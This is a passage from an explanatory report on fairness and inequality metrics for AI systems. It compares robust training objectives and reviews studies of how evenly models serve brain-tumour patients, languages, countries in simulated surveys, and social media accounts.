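| CVaR, s = 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.250 | s is below 0.6 | 3% |
| Tilted, t = 5 | 0.214 | 0.191 | t is above 2.8 | almost 100% |
| Rank-weighted, k = 5 | 0.306 | 0.253 | k is 2 or more | 5% |
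| Power mean, q = 1 | 0.200 | 0.190 | q is above 0.7 | 20% |
| Highest loss | 0.500 | 0.350 | always | 100% |

CVaR and the rank-weighted objective limit the effect of a bad label, because they give the worst example the same weight however large its loss is. In this case the chi-square weight wouldn't change either if the loss were 50 instead of 5, but the power mean's weight would rise to 72 per cent. The tilted loss is the most sensitive to the bad label, giving it more than half the weight even at t = 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a positive t magnifies outliers.

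### Training without group labels

Developers accept this risk because objectives applied to single examples need no group labels. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, notes that these objectives can make performance more consistent even when nobody's group is known. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) explains that CVaR protects any subgroup of a given size, as Hashimoto and colleagues' method did.

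That protection is weaker when each example is simply right or wrong. If every loss is 0 or 1, the error rate determines the whole loss distribution and therefore every objective in the table. CVaR, for example, is the error rate divided by s, up to a maximum of 1. None of these objectives can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, however the errors are distributed across groups. The Gini of right-or-wrong outcomes equals the error rate for the same reason. Log losses vary more, but the extra weight may then reflect the model's overconfidence more than anyone's disadvantage.

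If group labels are available, averaging within each group first makes bad labels much less of a problem, since one hardly changes the average of a thousand examples. A developer can also use one objective within groups and another across them. *Quantile Risk Control* did so in an experiment on ranking applicants for nursery places, where it controlled CVaR separately for families in different financial circumstances. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) measures the risk for each group, then combines these risks using a second measure that penalises unusually high values.

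Li and colleagues extend the tilted loss to two levels for data that are both noisy and unbalanced. A negative t gives high losses less weight, so a developer could use a negative t within each group and a positive t across groups. For the hundred examples with one bad label, the ordinary average is 0.248, while the tilted loss at t = −1 is 0.210, close to the 0.2 of the correctly labelled examples. However, the calculation would be the same if the hundredth example were correctly labelled and came from someone the model serves very badly.

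## What have these measures found in AI systems?

Evaluators have applied inequality indices and worst-group metrics to medical scans, languages, national populations and social media. They often find that more accurate systems are also more equal. That finding depends heavily on the index, and can depend just as much on how each language or country is weighted.

### Patients with brain tumours

The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. *Fairboard* cites an analysis of 691 of them, which found that 95.5 per cent had no demographic information about the patients in their evaluations. *Fairboard* tests 18 publicly available models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans, most of them entries in the BraTS competitions of 2018 to 2023. Each model outlined the tumours of 648 patients.

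A patient's benefit is how closely the model's outline matches one drawn by an expert. The Dice coefficient, the usual score, is twice the volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The researchers used seven scores of this general kind for each of four tumour regions. They left out 72 patients whose expert outlines showed only swelling and computed seven inequality indices across the other 576.

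Two of the seven indices, GE(2) and a rescaled coefficient of variation, always rank models in the same order, so the combined equality ranking counts that order twice. The Atkinson index uses ε = 0.5. At that setting, if one patient's score is half another's, a small gain for the lower-scoring patient counts only 1.4 times as much as the same gain for the other. A doctor who worries mainly about the worst outlines would probably want a higher ε.

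More accurate models generally had lower inequality. An entry from 2023 ranked first on both accuracy and equality. The same four models, all from 2021 or 2023, took the top four places whether accuracy counted for 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the combined ranking.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because relative indices fall when every score rises by the same amount, and scores near the upper limit of 1 have little room to differ. But two of the seven scores are distances between the outlines, which have no upper limit, and relative indices of those distances stay the same if a model halves every patient's distance. *Fairboard* reports the same general association for these two scores, which is better evidence that the newer models really are more even.

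The paper also estimates that differences between patients account for 31 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between models for 4 to 22 per cent, depending on the region and the score. Some patients therefore get a poor outline from nearly every model, and a hospital could not help them much by switching to another of the 18.

This doesn't show that the models treat those patients unfairly. Outlines were worse for patients who had only a biopsy than for those whose tumour was completely removed. The researchers suggest that tumours with blurred edges are hard for surgeons to remove and for software to outline. Experts also disagree about where to draw the outline. When two experts outline the part of a tumour that takes up contrast dye, the Dice score between them is typically 0.75 to 0.85, so some low scores may reflect the expert's outline more than the model's.

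Sex and age had small effects. Men's whole-tumour outlines were better by 0.13 standard deviations, and the effect of age was inconsistent. Tumour type mattered far more. For one region of the tumour, patients with tumours other than glioblastoma scored 1.37 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for other factors. That estimate is less certain because only 55 patients had such tumours. An index calculated over all 576 patients does not identify this group.

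### Thirty languages and nine models

Researchers can use data on languages to check how much of the link between accuracy and equality depends on the index. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine recent language models play 14 dialogue games in the 24 official languages of the European Union and six others. In one game, a model describes a word without using certain other words, and another copy of the model tries to guess it. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games that the model finishes without breaking the rules, multiplied by how well it plays them. Each model played about 400 games in each language.

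The means and standard deviations below come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The normalised standard deviation follows the definition proposed by Permanyer and colleagues, who divide the standard deviation by its largest possible value at the same mean.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Normalised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
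| GPT-5.4 | 88.8 | 4.9 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.6 | 6.3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.5 | 7.0 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 53.0 | 8.8 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.3 | 9.7 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9 | 6.1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 16.0 | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

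The models rank in almost the same order for equality as for accuracy when equality is measured by the coefficient of variation, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When it is measured by the normalised standard deviation, the correlation is only 0.18, which with nine models shows no clear relationship. In the most extreme case, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Apertus vary by about the same number of points across languages, but the coefficient of variation is five times as high for Apertus because its mean score is so low.

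Apertus would be a poor choice on these grounds, because GPT-5.4's lowest score, 74.1 in Romanian, is more than three times Apertus's highest. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 both beat all seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in every official EU language. The open-weight models also dropped further from their English results. In their weakest EU language, which was always Irish or Maltese, they scored between 11 and 62 per cent of their own English result, while the two commercial models never fell below 80 per cent of theirs.

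### Does a language count once, or once per speaker?

Hakimov and colleagues weight each language equally, so Maltese counts as much as German. Weighting by number of speakers changes the results. The table compares GPT-5.4 with GLM-5.2, the best of the open-weight models, over the 24 EU languages. The speaker weights are rough. They treat each EU country's residents as speakers of its main language, except that they split Belgium between Dutch and French and allow 100,000 speakers for Irish.

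| | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 74.1 (Romanian) | 40.5 (Irish) |
| Mean, languages weighted equally | 88.7 | 62.1 |
| Mean, weighted by speakers | 89.6 | 65.3 |
| Gini, languages weighted equally | 0.028 | 0.053 |
| Gini, weighted by speakers | 0.024 | 0.023 |

GLM-5.2's performance across languages is nearly twice as unequal as GPT-5.4's when every language counts equally, but the two are level when languages are weighted by their number of speakers. GLM-5.2 does worst in Irish and Maltese, which together have well under a million speakers, while GPT-5.4 does worst in Romanian, which has about 19 million in the EU.

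Either weighting can be right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to write to the Union's institutions in any treaty language and receive an answer in the same language. If a system answers such letters, poor service in Irish breaches that commitment however few people write in it, so it makes sense to weight languages equally or just report the lowest score. A study of how a model's benefits are spread across Europeans should weight languages by their number of speakers. Even then, many people who speak Irish or Maltese also speak English and can switch, so a low score may harm them less than it would harm someone who speaks only Romanian.

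The scores also depend on the quality of the translated games. One language model translated them and another checked the result. Native speakers checked six of the thirty languages, but not Romanian or Lithuanian, GPT-5.4's two weakest. Poor translation could account for part of its low scores in these two languages, although in each of them at least one model finished 86 per cent or more of its games.

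### Is it the language or the test?

Comparing models with people helps show whether a low score in a language reflects a model's weakness in that language or a harder or badly translated test. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave short scenarios in 12 languages to three models from 2024 and 2025 and to 40 native speakers of each language. One scenario is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The Gini below weights the languages equally.

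| | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.98 (Japanese) | 0.94 (five languages) | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 (Spanish) | 0.59 (Japanese) | 0.35 | 0.063 |
| Grok-3 | 0.92 (Spanish) | 0.59 (Japanese) | 0.33 | 0.061 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 (Italian) | 0.51 (Japanese) | 0.42 | 0.083 |

All three models did worst in Japanese, the language in which people did best, so the Japanese questions were clear and easy enough to answer. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on these yes-or-no questions was 0.51, about what random guessing would give.

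None of the models performed best in English, and English was not always the best-served language in the watermark audit either. GPT-4o scored 0.82 in English and 0.92 in Catalan, which has far fewer speakers. Accuracy tended to be higher in languages closer to Spanish, while similarity to English had a weaker or even opposite effect. An evaluator who measures only how far each language falls behind English would miss part of this inequality. The largest shortfall was in Japanese, which has more than 100 million speakers, so weighting languages by number of speakers would not make it disappear.

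The size of the gap also depends on what the test asks for. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) compared ordinary benchmarks, whose questions are fixed, with tests that generate new versions of mathematics problems or check whether an answer follows precise instructions. The gaps below are the differences between the best and worst results of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, across English, French and Spanish.

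| Test | Gap between best and worst language |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, multiple choice | 3.0 points |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 4.8 points |
| School mathematics, newly generated problems | 8.6 points |
| School mathematics, fixed problems | 14.4 points |
| Following precise instructions | 31 points |

A developer could report a gap of 3 points or 31 points for the same model and the same three languages, depending on the test. Aya Expanse, which its maker markets for multilingual ability, had an average gap of 5.9 points on the fixed benchmarks and 25.9 points on following instructions.

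New kinds of test do not always reveal larger gaps. The mathematics gap was smaller with newly generated problems. When Ojewale and colleagues included languages with little training data, the gap in following instructions tended to be smaller than the gap in reading comprehension. Yoruba scored only 12 to 23 per cent on following instructions, but other languages did badly too, so a small gap may just mean that a model serves nearly everyone poorly.

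### Equal compared with what?

Different languages usually appear in different benchmarks, which makes raw averages misleading. In MEGA, a collection of results from 2023, Haitian Creole appears only in a test that most models do well on, so its average score puts it among the ten best-served languages. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) corrects for this, and Haitian Creole drops to 34th.

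Their method treats each score as the sum of an effect for the language, one for the task and one for the model, plus noise. From these effects they estimate what a typical model would score on each task in each language. They then divide a model's actual score by this expected score:

normalised score = actual score / score expected of a typical model

The index is the coefficient of variation of a model's normalised scores across all tasks and languages. The calculation used 1,364 results for 13 models and variants, all now old.

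| Model | Mean normalised score | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| mT5-Base | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| mBERT | 1.04 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's models performed better and more evenly from one generation to the next. But GPT-4 still performed less evenly than mT5-Base and mBERT, two much smaller models trained for the specific tasks, even though its mean performance was higher.

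Translating the questions into English made text-davinci-003's scores more equal across languages. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the coefficient of variation of the raw scores fell from 0.14 to 0.09 across the same 15 languages. The coefficient across all available tests fell much more, from 0.46 to 0.13, but the translated results leave out two sets of reading questions on which the model did very badly without translation in some languages, such as 5.8 out of 100 in Telugu.

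Dividing by the expected score also changes what the index treats as equal. A typical model scores about 80 in Dutch and 23 in Wolof on a typical task. A model that scored exactly as expected in every language would have an index of zero, even though its Dutch score was more than three times its Wolof score. Hu and colleagues chose this standard because they want to know whether a model does as well in each language as current resources allow. Like minimax regret, the index leaves out any disadvantage that all the available models share. The paper's estimates of the expected scores show that disadvantage, so it helps to read the index alongside them.

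### Simulated survey answers from 59 countries

Some researchers now ask language models to answer surveys as members of a particular population would, because surveying people is slow and expensive. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works equally well for different countries. The researchers told nine open-weight models to answer as, for example, a woman aged 18 to 24 from Ethiopia, and compared the answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey. The test covered 160 questions and 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries.

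Accuracy is measured as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions of answers are. The researchers average accuracy over the groups in each country, then compute four measures over the 59 country averages, weighting every country equally. Across the models, average accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, the gap between the best and worst country from 0.10 to 0.14, and the Gini coefficient from 0.016 to 0.031.

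These Ginis are tiny because of the scale. A model with no information about a country that spread its answers evenly over the options would still overlap with the real answers and score well above zero. If, for example, such a model scored 0.4 for every country and an evaluator counted only accuracy above 0.4 as a benefit, the Gini for GLM-4-9B would rise from 0.028 to about 0.060.

The pattern of differences between countries is clearer than their size. Most of the models were more accurate for countries with higher income per head, more internet use and better-rated governments. In the survey, over 95 per cent of Iraqis and about 60 per cent of Americans said they trusted their family completely. When GLM-4-9B simulated the respondents, the figure was around 40 per cent for both. On more than half of the questions, the answers of its simulated Iraqis were closer to those of real Americans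 than to those of real Iraqis.

Jian and colleagues recognise that a uniformly bad model would look perfectly equal, so they also report a composite of accuracy and equality:

composite = √((1 − average accuracy) × coefficient of variation)

Lower values are better. The composite has the same weakness as the index. If a model's accuracy were 0.1 for every country, its coefficient of variation and composite would both be zero, the best possible result. The problem also affects the real ranking, where ChatGLM3-6B has the best composite of the nine models, ahead of GLM-4-9B.

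| | ChatGLM3-6B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.675 | 0.739 |
| Accuracy for the worst-served country | about 0.62 | about 0.66 |
| Gap between best and worst country | 0.096 | 0.140 |
| Gini | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| Composite (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.113 |
| Sen mean (higher is better) | 0.664 | 0.719 |

GLM-4-9B is more accurate both on average and for its worst-served country, but it ranks lower on the composite because it does even better for its best-served countries. The Sen mean and maximin both rank it first.

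When the researchers gave a model a group's real answers to three related questions before it simulated that group, accuracy usually rose and inequality fell. With one way of choosing those questions, GLM-4-9B's average accuracy rose to 0.768 and its Gini fell to 0.015. This approach needs survey data from the groups being simulated, so it helps least with countries that nobody has surveyed.

Asking in the local language was less dependable. Asked in English, Qwen2.5-72B predicted that every Jordanian would choose freedom over security, when 90 per cent had chosen security. Asked in Arabic, it predicted that 79 per cent would choose security. But for four of the eight models tested this way, the gains went mainly to some language groups, and inequality shifted rather than shrank.

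A second survey, covering 20 countries and different topics, also showed differences between countries, but a different model was most equal. ChatGLM3-6B, the most equal by the Gini index on the World Values Survey, came fourth on the second survey. More than half of the 20 countries are European, so it provides little evidence about the regions where accuracy was lowest.

It is also debatable whether a country's people benefit when a model simulates them accurately. The immediate beneficiary is the researcher or company that wanted the survey. Iraqis would gain if better simulations led to products or policies that suited them, but they might prefer to be surveyed directly.

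### Exposure on social media

In *Measuring disparate outcomes of content recommendation algorithms with distributional inequality metrics*, Lazovich and colleagues (2022) applied measures of income inequality to the exposure people received through Twitter's algorithmic timeline. They also used the measures to identify which content-suggestion algorithms contributed more to the skew in exposure.

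Giving every account the same number of views is not an obvious goal, because readers would have to see less of what interests them. An urgent warning from a national weather service also ought to reach more people than a personal photo.

The Gini also depends on which accounts the auditor includes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts post something and each gets 500 views. The Gini is zero among the accounts that post but 0.9 among all accounts, because the other 900 get no views, though many of them may have joined only to read. A high Gini alone is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm. An auditor would learn more by comparing two versions of the timeline over the same accounts, such as an algorithmic one and a chronological one, and checking which authors gained or lost and whether readers were better off.

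### Use is not the same as benefit

Inequality in who uses AI can be much larger than inequality among its users. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country use an assistant and it succeeds on 90 per cent of their requests, while in another country 20 per cent use it and it succeeds on 80 per cent. A test of the assistant would show a difference of only ten percentage points. But if each user makes the same number of requests, the first country gets 3.4 times as many successes per resident.

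An inequality index calculated from national usage rates can weight countries equally or by population, but either way it leaves out differences within countries, such as those between well-off city dwellers and everyone else.

More use does not always mean more benefit. If people repeat a request until it works, someone with a success rate of 0.9 needs about 1.1 attempts on average, and someone with a rate of 0.5 needs 2. The worse-served person makes 80 per cent more requests for the same result, so they would appear better off in an index of use.

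Spending can mislead in the same way. Developers usually pay for commercial models by the token, a word or part of a word, and the same text can take more tokens in one language than in another. In the dialogue games, Hakimov and colleagues found that the median non-English language cost 31 per cent more to run than English and scored 10 per cent lower. If both figures applied to one language, its speakers would get about 30 per cent less performance per dollar than English speakers, and their higher bills would look like heavier use.
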